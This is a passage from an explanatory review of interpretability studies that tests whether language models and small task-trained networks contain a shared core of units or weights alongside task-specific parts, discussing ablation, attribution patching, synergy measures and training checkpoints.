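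The team then trained networks on 15 tasks and measured variance separately for each task's stimulus, memory and response periods. Tasks that required memory of a direction shared a ring, while tasks that required memory of a category shared a pair of fixed points. Silencing the cluster that turns a remembered direction into a response harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. Even in those tasks, activity during the stimulus period stayed nearly the same. A few task periods used units that were largely inactive in other periods, such as the period when the network had to respond immediately in the opposite direction.

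Networks with tanh had similar clusters, but these lay along combinations of units. The 2019 method sorted single units, which is why it found so few clusters in these networks.

These networks are best described as collections of reusable parts. A part serves more than one task, but neither paper describes a cluster that every task needs. The closest is a cluster in the 2019 network that was selective mainly while the network was responding, since nearly every task requires a response at some point. However, Driscoll and colleagues found separate clusters for immediate and delayed responses, so responses did not all rely on one shared cluster.

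How much the tasks share also depends on which tasks the researchers choose. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed 20 networks, each trained on five tasks that involved choosing between offers. The networks used largely the same combinations of units for four of the tasks. The fifth task required memory because it presented the offers one after another, and the networks used almost entirely different combinations for it. If the study had left out this task, the networks would have appeared to consist mostly of a core.

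### Units that respond to sentences

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied a localiser to 18 language models. Neuroscientists use this method to find the brain's language network by comparing activity during two conditions that differ in one respect. The team gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and selected the 1% of units whose activation was most reliably higher for sentences.

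The units were the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer, rather than neurons. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 of these numbers after each, for a total of 131,072 units, and the method selects 1,310 of them. Every earlier layer adds to these numbers, so removing one can disrupt the work of many neurons at once.

The team then ablated units in ten of the models and ran three sets of language tests. The table shows the results averaged over the tests and the models.

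| Units removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.3% |
| Top 0.125% for language | 61.0% |
| Top 1% for language | 44.8% |
| Random 1% | 70.9% |

One of the tests measures how often a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Scores on it fell from 83% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B without its language units mostly repeated the word "fool".

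The random control usually did little harm, lowering scores by less than 3 points in nine of the models, but in Gemma-2B it lowered them by more than 9. Some of the random units in that model probably mattered for reasons unrelated to language. The same could be true of some selected units, and a control that matched the selected units' typical activation would help to rule this out.

Similar localisers for reasoning gave mixed results. One compared hard and easy sums, a contrast that activates the brain's multiple-demand network. Removing the selected units lowered the average score on multiple-choice mathematics from 37.5% to 34.3%, but removing random units lowered it to 35.7%. Phi-3.5-Mini showed the clearest difference, losing 8 points without the selected units and none without random ones. Several other models scored close to the guessing level of 25% even when intact, so their scores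 had little room to fall.

The localiser for social reasoning compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. Removing the selected units lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 79% to 64%, while removing random units lowered it to 70%. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing random units lowered accuracy far more (from 82% to 47%) than removing the selected ones (to 77%).

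The language units are nonetheless the best candidates for a core in these models. They look specialised because they respond more strongly to ordinary sentences than to equations or computer code. But AlKhamissi and colleagues remark that removing them leaves a model unable to do any task given in words, which includes every task for a language model. If so, the units would be necessary for every task, including mathematics. The team did not report mathematics scores after removing these units, so this is an inference from how badly the models then handled language.

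### Four domains in larger models

A much larger study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), directly compared the units for different kinds of reasoning. It tested six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The team chose these domains because each is associated with a different network in the human brain.

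Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each feed-forward neuron $i$, the team computed

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i \mathcal{L},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each version and $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ is how strongly the preference for the correct answer depends on the neuron. This procedure, attribution patching, estimates what would happen if the neuron had its activation from the other version. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on one version and 1 on the other, and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that responds differently to the two versions but does not affect the answer scores 0.

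The team took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, or about 1,300 to 2,500 per model, and measured the Jaccard overlap between tasks. In the ablation test, they removed one task's neurons and measured accuracy on the other tasks. The table gives overlaps in per cent and accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
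|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

In all six models, tasks from the same domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains. However, the averages in the last row depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 pairs within a domain. Some of those tasks are very similar, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two written as words. If each domain is weighted equally, the average loss within a domain is 19 points instead of 26. For social reasoning, the losses inside and outside the domain do not differ by a statistically significant amount.

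Tasks in the same domain also use similar words and formats, which might explain why they share neurons. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks according to the similarity of their prompts. Groups based on neuron overlap matched the four domains more closely (0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match) than groups based on the best of four measures of prompt similarity (0.39). Domain still had an effect on overlap after a statistical adjustment for prompt similarity, though the effect was much smaller with the best measure (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the three cruder ones (0.38 to 0.47).

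The team also ran the procedure on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that could do the language tasks but not the others. The procedure separated language from reasoning but did not separate the kinds of reasoning. The team takes this as evidence that the domains do not come from the wording. However, GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, which weakens the evidence because the method had little difference to attribute to any neuron.

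Format could still explain some of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. Three of the social tasks also begin with two solved examples, so comparing them with the physical tasks would help separate the effects of format and domain.

The large losses in the table depend on how the team removed neurons. They gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the other version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also set the neurons to zero, and accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 8.5 points within the domain and by at most 0.7 points in other domains. The neurons are still selective on this test, but the model works fairly well without them.

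The results for formal reasoning also suggest a difference from the brain, where the multiple-demand network is active during hard tasks of many kinds. A comparable set of neurons should also matter for physical and social problems, but removing the neurons for formal tasks lowered scores on physical, social and language tasks by only 3 points on average, so these neurons seem more specialised.

### Did any neurons serve all four domains?

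Han and colleagues label a neuron as shared if it was selected for two or more domains, and do not say how many were selected for all four. Their averages do limit how many could be selected for every task. If two sets of the same size have a Jaccard overlap of $J$, the fraction of each set that they share is

$$\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

The average overlap between language tasks and other tasks is 1.0%, which makes the shared fraction about 2%. A neuron selected for every task would be shared by every pair of tasks, so at most about 2% of a set, or roughly 26 to 50 neurons in models with 1.3 to 2.5 million, could be common to all the tasks. More neurons than that could serve at least one task in each domain.

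Any neurons shared by every task would also be in every language set, but removing those sets lowered accuracy in the other domains by less than half a point on average. If such neurons existed, most tasks did not need them.

This counts against a core only among the neurons that attribution patching can select. A neuron that detects arithmetic problems will usually have the same activation for two versions of a problem, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so its score will be 0. Replacing activations with those from the other version also misses such a neuron, because its activation doesn't change. The scores also come only from the last token before the answer, so they leave out neurons that maintain an attention sink on the first token.

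The method therefore finds neurons that help distinguish between answers, so its sets would almost entirely omit a core that did the same preparatory processing on both versions.

Neurons with lower scores show some sign of being shared more widely across tasks. The next table repeats the comparison with larger sets and adds the overlap expected from random sets.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domain | Overlap between domains | Random overlap | Between domains, relative to random |
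|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 96 times |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 60 times |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 9 times |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 4 times |

At the widest setting, two tasks from different domains share almost as many neurons as two from the same domain, and chance accounts for only a quarter of the overlap between different domains. The domains separate mostly among the highest-scoring neurons, but sharing between domains also exceeds chance by the largest factor there. The chance estimates are somewhat too low because the neurons selected for most domains lie mainly in the middle and late layers, but that would not explain a factor of 60.

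An overlap of 10.2% means that two tasks from different domains share about 19% of their top 5% of units. Zhou and colleagues found that 15% to 24% were shared among the top 6.25% of neurons inside experts. The scores used to rank the neurons differ too much for a close comparison, but these results give no sign that dense models share far more neurons between subjects than MoE models do.

Removing the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43 points within the domain and by nearly 17 in other domains. The drop in other domains could reflect the loss of shared neurons or the ordinary effect of damaging 5% of the network, and we can't tell which without a control that removes random neurons.

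The findings about language appear to contradict those of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models became incoherent when language units were removed. Han and colleagues removed language neurons with almost no effect on reasoning, but they found those neurons by comparing "the key" with "the keys". That contrast selects neurons that handle singular and plural, which a model can do arithmetic without. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which selects whatever responds to meaningful text, and a model needs that for any written problem. In an illustrative run, Qwen2.5-32B answered a question about an old rubber band with its language neurons set to zero, and it made grammatical errors but reached the right physical conclusions. The difference between residual-stream units and neurons probably matters too.

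### Weights that matter in three languages

Both studies rely on contrasts, which cancel whatever the two conditions have in common. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, looked for the common part directly. They took six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained each one further on novels in English, Chinese and French, separately for each language. The importance of a weight $\theta_i$ for language $L$ is its size multiplied by the total size of its gradients during this training:

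$$I_L(\theta_i) = |\theta_i| \sum_t \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_L}{\partial \theta_i^{(t)}}\right|.$$

The core is the 1% of weights in each layer and component with the highest importance summed over the three languages. Setting these weights to zero destroyed the ability to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English Wikipedia articles rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only about 150,000, so the damaged model concentrated its probability on wrong tokens.

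The study's main purpose was to compare the models with the brain. The researchers used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. They tested how well each model's internal vectors for the text predicted the listeners' brain activity, measured as a correlation. Removing the core reduced this correlation by 60% on average. It also caused the vectors for the three languages, which had formed separate groups, to overlap.

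To find weights specific to a language, the team ranked all weights by importance for each language and scored a weight by

$$S_A = P_A - \max(P_B, P_C),$$

where $P_A$ is its percentile for the language in question and $P_B$ and $P_C$ are its percentiles for the other two. Removing the top 1% on this score left the languages separate and did much less harm. The correlation fell most for native speakers of the matching language. Removing the English or French weights affected English and French listeners more than Chinese listeners.

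Cui and colleagues conclude that the models have a shared backbone with specialisations for each language. The damage shows that a small share of weights is indispensable, but the scores do not quite select what the names suggest, because a sum can be high due to a single language. A weight with scores of 9, 0 and 0 has a higher total than one with 2, 2 and 2, although only the second matters in every language. Taking the lowest of the three scores would be a stricter way to find a core.

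The comparison between core and language-specific weights is also uneven. A weight at the 60th percentile for French and the 10th for the other languages has a French score of 0.50. One at the 99th percentile for French and the 90th for the others scores only 0.09, though it matters more for French. The core therefore consists of very important weights, while the language-specific sets may contain many that are only moderately important. That difference alone would explain some of the gap between the two ablations.

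The team removed random weights as a control, and they argue that this makes general damage a less likely explanation for the loss of correlation with the brain. But importance is proportional to a weight's size, so the core's weights are larger than those in a random sample. Removing large weights from outside the core would be a fairer control. The researchers acknowledge that the collapse in language ability could explain part of the result, and suggest comparing models with equal overall damage.

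A core of weights need not be a core of neurons either. If the removed 1% of weights were spread evenly, a neuron with 4,000 incoming weights would lose about 40, and every neuron would belong partly to the core. In the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the removed attention weights were concentrated in certain heads, but the removed feed-forward weights were more spread out.

### "Core neurons" that change with the text

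In the earlier paper *CoreInfer*, Wang, Vahidian and colleagues (2024) used "core" to mean the neurons that a given text needs, which is nearly the opposite of a stable set. They wanted to make dense models run faster by computing only those neurons. For each token, they selected the 40% of positively activated neurons with the highest activation. The text's core neurons were the ones selected most often across all its tokens.

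The set is stable within one text. Adding 64 tokens of fluent continuation to a 256-token passage changed only about 6% of the set. The model can therefore select neurons while processing the prompt and use the same ones to generate the reply. About 20% of neurons were enough to answer questions and extract information with little loss, while translation needed about 40%. On an older graphics card, selecting neurons this way made a model with 6.7 billion parameters run about ten times faster than it did with the standard software.

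The set of core neurons changes with the text's meaning. News stories about sport had similar core neurons, which differed from those for business stories, especially in deeper layers. These neurons are therefore closer to a recruited periphery than to a core. Some may appear in every text's set, but the paper does not count them.

### What each choice of tasks can reveal

Each study can find a core only if its inputs and its measure allow one to appear.

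| Study | Inputs compared | How a core would appear | Why the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 network; Driscoll and colleagues | Stimuli within each task | Units with high variance in every task | A core with constant activity has no variance |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Sentences and non-words | Selected units that every task needs | A core that is equally active on non-words cancels out |
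| Han and colleagues | Two versions of one problem | Neurons selected for every task | A core that is equally active on both versions cancels out |
| Cui and colleagues | Novels in three languages | Weights with high total importance | Weights needed only for stories would count as core |
| CoreInfer | Texts on different topics | Neurons in every text's set | Common words could put neurons in every set |

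The laboratory tasks for small networks combine a few steps in different ways, so the networks, not surprisingly, learned a part for each step. The three sets of novels are in different languages, but a model has to do much the same thing with each. Weights that matter in all three could belong to a core for fiction, for text in general or for everything the model does. Only the 46 tasks used by Han and colleagues are varied enough to distinguish these possibilities, but their use of paired problems removes most of what the tasks share.

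For that reason, the specialists that Han and colleagues found and the core that Cui and colleagues found could exist in the same network. Han and colleagues' study would miss a neuron that does the same work for every problem. In Cui and colleagues' study, a neuron that distinguishes floating from sinking would be hard to notice, because only a small part of a novel would need it. Dense models could therefore have a necessary core and a specialised periphery, but no study has yet measured both in the same model on the same tasks.

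## Does a core appear in how a model's parts interact?

Studies that count how often units are used look at each unit separately. A core can also be defined by how units connect, as in Borgatti and Everett's model, where core members link densely to one another. Several teams have applied this idea to language models, mostly by measuring which parts become more and less active together as the model processes text. The most ambitious claim, which depends on a method of dividing up information, is that language models have a "synergistic core" in their middle layers.

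### Redundancy and synergy

Information about a target is synergistic when it is available only from two inputs together. For example, the exclusive-or of two coin tosses is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match, so one coin alone gives no information about it, but both together determine it. Information is redundant when either input alone is enough, as when both inputs always equal the target.

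Most real cases mix the two, along with information that only one input carries. Let $I(X;Y)$ be the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The redundant part $R$, the unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$ and the synergistic part $S$ then satisfy

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S, \qquad I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2.$$

These are three equations with four unknowns, so the researcher has to choose a rule for one of the unknowns. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a common rule, which sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. This gives the right answer in both examples above.

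It gives a strange answer when the target is simply the pair of coin results. Each coin then provides one bit and the two together provide two. The rule reports one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, although the coins have nothing in common and nobody needs to combine them. Riedl and Rosas note that, outside special cases such as Gaussian variables, the rule gives only an upper limit on redundancy. The equations imply that

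$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + R,$$

so any overestimate of redundancy inflates synergy by the same amount.

### A band of middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this to attention heads. They had models generate 100 tokens for each of 60 prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue that shows empathy. At every token they recorded the length of each head's output vector.

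For each pair of heads, they measured how much information the two current values carry about both values at the next token. They split this information using integrated information decomposition, which extends the scheme above to quantities that change over time, and kept the part that is synergistic at both steps and the part that is redundant at both. A head's synergy and redundancy scores are the averages of these two parts over all pairs that include it.

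The team then ranked the heads from lowest to highest on each score and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. On average, this synergy-redundancy rank was highest in the middle layers. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the units were experts instead of heads.

The team calls the middle layers the "synergistic core" and the rest the "redundant periphery". The ranks don't fully support these names, because the differences in rank always add up to zero over all heads. Some heads therefore come out as synergistic even if every pair in the model has far more redundancy than synergy. The team also rescaled each model's values to run from 0 to 1, which hides how much the layers differ.

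The pattern comes from training. In Pythia-1B, a model with published snapshots from throughout its training, it was absent at the earliest steps and formed gradually, so the architecture alone can't explain it. But a network can learn many things that would raise these scores, some of which may not involve combining information.

Two unrelated heads that each predict one bit of their own next value are equivalent to the earlier pair of coins. The usual extension of the minimum rule takes the smallest of the four values that relate either head's present to either head's future. Under this rule, the heads have two bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, with negative values elsewhere in the decomposition to balance the total. (The paper's own formula takes the minimum separately for each value of the target, while Riedl and Rosas, one of whom worked on both papers, describe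 the plain minimum. The two rules agree for the coins.) A head may therefore rank high because it predicts its own next value, even if it has nothing to do with other heads.

A low rank may also have a simple explanation. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, correlated the same kind of signal between heads. Heads in one layer all read the same residual stream, and this shared input inflated their correlations by orders of magnitude. Li and colleagues therefore also computed correlations after removing the part that the size of the residual stream predicts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such correction, so heads in the early and late layers might look redundant because they respond to the same changes in the stream.

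Another limit is that the method examines only pairs of attention heads, so its scores could completely miss synergy among three or more. For example, if a target depends on whether three coins show an odd number of tails, knowing any two of the coins doesn't help predict it.

### The comparison with the brain

The procedure copies a 2022 brain-imaging study by Luppi and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the language-model paper. As Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues summarise it, redundancy dominated in the sensory and motor areas. Synergy was highest in the default mode and executive control networks, which neuroscientists associate with complex thought, and it was higher in humans than in other primates. The core is again in a different place from the temporal core of Bassett and colleagues, which consisted mostly of sensory and motor areas.

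A network whose links represent synergy between units has high global efficiency, which means that short paths connect most pairs of units. A network based on redundancy is more modular, with units linked mainly to others in their own group. Both patterns appeared in every language model the team examined, as they had in the brain.

Using the same method on brains and models makes them easier to compare, but any bias in the method could affect both results. Efficiency and modularity depend on how strong and uneven the links are, and the paper compares the two networks with each other, not with degree-preserving random networks. Li and colleagues did use such a baseline for the communities they found.

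Li and colleagues also found that models differed in how closely the connection strength between heads tracked their joint activity. They estimated connection strength from the weights, by measuring how strongly each head writes into the directions that later heads read. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation between connection strength and joint activity was about 0.20 in both the middle and the late layers. In Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads, it was 0.40 in the early layers and slightly negative in the late ones.

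### Removing or training the synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the core's importance in three ways. First, they disabled heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared this with five random orders. The measure was the average KL divergence between the intact and the damaged model's predictions,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_t^{\text{intact}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{ablated}}\right),$$

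with both models reading the text that the intact one had written. This prevents early errors from building up. Disabling synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than a random order did, in all four models tested.

Second, they added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads and tested the models on competition mathematics. This lowered accuracy much more than adding noise to randomly chosen heads did, and adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered it least.

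Third, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the best results. Under supervised training, which has the model imitate worked solutions, all three choices worked equally well. The team suggests that supervised training mostly leads to memorisation, which any part of the network can do, while reinforcement learning leads to generalisation.

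The paper reports the advantage as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread between runs, with a small correction for having few runs. It was about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant ones. Each group had only five runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is wide, from about 0 to 2.8. A large g doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in accuracy, because even a small gain can produce a large g when results vary little between runs.

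None of these tests compared groups with the same number of heads in each layer. In a model with 32 layers, a quarter of the heads would fill eight layers. The most synergistic quarter comes largely from the middle of the network, while a random quarter takes a few heads from every layer. The tests therefore compare heavy damage in one region with light damage everywhere. Concentrated damage alone probably doesn't explain the results, because the redundant heads also cluster in certain layers and adding noise to them did little harm. But the middle layers could matter more for mathematics whether or not their heads are synergistic.

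A better control would draw random heads from each layer in the same numbers as the synergistic set. Other studies routinely do this. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, compares the features it removes from Gemma 3 with random ones from the same layers. Another control could compare the most and least synergistic heads within the middle layers.

Even if the synergistic heads passed such a test, they would not be the kind of core the hypothesis describes. They make up a quarter to a half of all heads, which is not a small set. The redundant early and late layers are not a periphery used only for particular tasks, because every layer processes every token. The paper also averages over its six kinds of prompt, so it does not show whether the same heads rank highest in each. It provides evidence that depth matters, and perhaps that heads at different depths interact differently.

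### Hubs that recur in every text

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, found a much smaller set. Their "neurons" are the numbers in a layer's hidden state, as in the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues. For each text, they correlated every pair of neurons across the tokens and treated the correlations as links. The hubs are the neurons with the strongest links overall. In two small Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs were hubs in every text.

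The team then set 1% of the units in a middle layer to zero, or about 51 of 5,120 in the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. Removing random units lowered accuracy on MMLU by less than 1%. Removing the most active units lowered it by at least 20%, and removing the top hubs lowered it by 45% to 70% across five models. These are probably relative losses, since a drop of 70 percentage points would put even a model that scored 90% below chance.

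This is good evidence of reuse and fairly good evidence of necessity, because removing the hubs did more harm than removing equally many highly active units. The periphery also matters in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where removing the 25% of units with the weakest links reduced accuracy by 11.7%.

However, the first token could create such hubs by itself. If two unrelated units vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 over 300 tokens, but both jump to 100 on the first, their correlation is about 0.97, even though only that token links them. The hubs may be the units that hold the massive activations Su and colleagues found on the first token, which would also explain why removing them does so much damage. Leaving the first token out of both the correlations and the ablation would show whether anything else connects the hubs.

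### Why hubs are not enough

*The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, by Deng and Jin, uses learned features instead of single numbers. The features come from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of small networks that approximate the layers of Gemma 3 models with features that are rarely active. Deng and Jin took 16,384 features from each feed-forward layer of two of these models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and linked features that were active together in a million tokens of educational web text.

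They found hubs, communities and short paths between most features, at values close to those for the brain's cortex. Both the hubs and the communities had recognisable meanings, from pieces of words to syntax and topics. But hubs can be the centres of separate groups, such as one for chemistry and one for law, rather than parts of one core. A core would require the hubs to link densely to each other and the other features to have few links among themselves. Strong communities make the last condition less likely, since they consist of links between these other features.

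A feature that is often active can also become a hub by chance. In a million tokens, a feature active on 30% of them will coincide about 3,000 times with an unrelated feature active on 1%. To correct for this in their network of neurons from Llama-3.1-8B, Shilov and colleagues linked two neurons only if both were influential on the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

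With that correction, most of the structure was local. The team found thousands of neuron communities, many with fewer than ten members, for jobs such as completing "each other" or closing a bracket. Communities of at most 128 neurons could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A few communities covered much more text than the others. By the team's automatic classification, 42% of the communities dealt with common phrases, while the 3% that dealt with grammar covered 15% of the explained prompts.

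There were also 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked among the five most influential in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. Out of some 430,000 neurons in the 30 layers studied, these are the obvious candidates for a core. The team excluded them from the communities and left them active when it switched off the rest of a layer, so its tests do not show whether the model needs them. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise discards features that are often active in unrelated contexts before looking for modules. Both choices make sense in a search for specialised groups, but they exclude the units that would make up a core.

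### Skills spread over communities

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied larger parts, which they call modules, in three versions of Llama. They used pruning to estimate how much each module matters for each dataset, and linked the datasets to the cognitive skills they require. Modules that support similar skills formed communities.

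Each community had its own mixture of skills, but the mixtures did not match categories from psychology such as memory, language and social cognition. Many modules also had links well beyond their own community. The team fine-tuned the community that best matched a skill. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning an equally large random set of modules, but it did not clearly improve accuracy, and fine-tuning every module worked best.

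Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills are spread across the network, in a way that resembles the brains of birds and small mammals more than the human brain. The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence than an ablation would be, because it shows that many parts of the network can learn a skill, but the original skill could still depend on one community. The study is evidence against modules that each specialise in one skill at this scale, though it leaves open whether some modules contribute to every skill.

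### A core for one task

"Core" means something else again in Schiffman (2026), *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*. There it is a subspace, a set of directions in a layer's hidden state, that one task needs. To find it, Schiffman collects the hidden states for many inputs in a matrix $H$ and the gradients of the task's output in a matrix $J$, then decomposes their product:

$$HJ^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

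The hidden states show which directions vary between inputs, and the gradients show which directions affect the answer. The largest values in $\Sigma$ belong to directions that do both.

The clearest case is subject-verb agreement, for which a single direction in a late layer was enough in six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). Schiffman scored the models by how often they preferred plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, a measure on which guessing gives 0.5.

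| Change to the hidden state | Agreement score in the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the direction | At least 0.91 |
| Remove the direction | At most 0.25 |
| Reverse the direction | At most 0.10 |

After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Removing the direction pushed the scores well below chance, so some other signal must have favoured the wrong verb. That signal could be the grammatical number of the nearer noun, "cabinets" in this example.

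Sentences also had similar positions along this direction in different models, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. In a simpler experiment, Schiffman trained three small transformers on the same random process and found a three-dimensional core in each. The cores pointed in almost completely different directions but carried nearly the same information. Two networks can therefore share a computation that comparing lists of their units would not reveal.

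A second task needed more dimensions. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to identify the name that occurs twice and choose the other. At the final token, a core of 7 to 21 dimensions was enough to produce the answer, but removing it had little effect on performance. Performance fell close to chance only when a second core, at the repeated name, was also removed. The smallest pair of cores necessary for the task had 16 to 143 dimensions in total.

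Redundancy may explain why disrupting a task takes more dimensions than performing it. In small networks that learned modular addition, the core grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions over long training, although the number sufficient for the task stayed the same. The extra dimensions held more copies of the same computation.

These findings differ from the core-periphery hypothesis in two ways. First, they concern a different kind of object. A direction that draws equally on all 4,096 numbers in a hidden state has only 1/4,096 of its squared length on each, so removing any one number would barely affect it. A study that ranks single units could therefore miss it entirely.

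More importantly, each of these cores belongs to one task. A network with a separate core for every task would resemble the modular network in the ten-unit example. To test whether tasks share a core, one could extract cores for many tasks and measure their overlap, or remove the agreement direction and test the model's arithmetic. Schiffman reports neither test, and acknowledges that the method has to start from a precise question about one behaviour.

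### A shared workspace

A subspace could still serve many tasks, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a candidate in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word or word piece in the vocabulary, the method finds the direction in the hidden state that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word or piece now or later. Typically around 25 of these directions are active at a time, from about a third of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5 until shortly before the output. They account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden state, but connect to the weights of far more components than other directions do.

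This is the closest thing so far to a small, densely connected core. In the same study, removing the ten most active directions at each position, over a wide enough band of layers, reduced accuracy to close to zero on questions that require two steps of unspoken reasoning. Performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing also fell sharply. The model could still classify sentiment, judge grammar and answer MMLU questions about as well as before, and most of its predictions on ordinary text changed little.

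The workspace is therefore necessary for a wide range of tasks, but not for nearly all tasks. Its active directions also change with the text, representing animals in one passage and countries in another. The tasks share a format and a set of connections, but the core-periphery hypothesis requires them to share the same units.

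## When does a core form in training, and does building one in help?

Most of the studies so far have examined finished models. A few developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Two teams have used these to follow individual neurons over time.

### Following neurons through training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory. They gave checkpoints of each model 906 facts of 12 kinds to complete, such as the city that is a country's capital. They then scored each neuron by how much its output raises the log-probability of the correct next token $w$:

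$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + o_v) - \log p(w \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream and $o_v$ is what the neuron adds to it, which in OLMoE includes the router's weight for the neuron's expert. The team calls this score Gated-LPI, for "log-probability increase". A neuron that raises the answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 scores ln 1.2, or 0.18. The score favours neurons that directly raise the answer's probability, and could miss one that only prepares information for later layers.

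At each checkpoint, the team selected the 1% of neurons with the largest absolute scores and compared them with the top 1% at the next checkpoint. They also disabled the most important neurons and attention heads. In these tests, they counted a fact as correct if the right token was among the model's ten most likely.

| | OLMoE | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of top feed-forward neurons, 10,000–70,000 steps | 22.2% | 6.3% |
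| Overlap of top feed-forward neurons, 100,000–600,000 steps | 25.3% | 6.1% |
| Share of positive updates held by the 1% of neurons that gained most | 48.9% | 26.4% |
| Loss of correct answers without the top attention head | 0.1% | 16.5% |
| Without the top ten heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Without the top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

These are Jaccard overlaps, which would be about 0.5% for random sets. An overlap of 25% means that roughly 40% of the top neurons remain at the next checkpoint, compared with 12% in the dense model. In OLMoE, the overlap dipped to 17% at 200,000 steps, then rose to 44% by the end of training at 1.2 million steps. In OLMo, it fell to 5%. OLMoE's core is therefore persistent mainly in comparison with the dense model's, since even at the end of training nearly four in ten of its neurons changed from one checkpoint to the next.

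The design of OLMoE accounts for a little of this persistence. The model has about a million expert neurons, but each token reaches only an eighth of them. If the facts always went to the same experts, the top 1% of all neurons would be the top 8% of those that ran, and random sets would overlap by about 4%, still far below 25%. The effect on concentration could be larger, because the top 8% of a group holds more than the top 1%.

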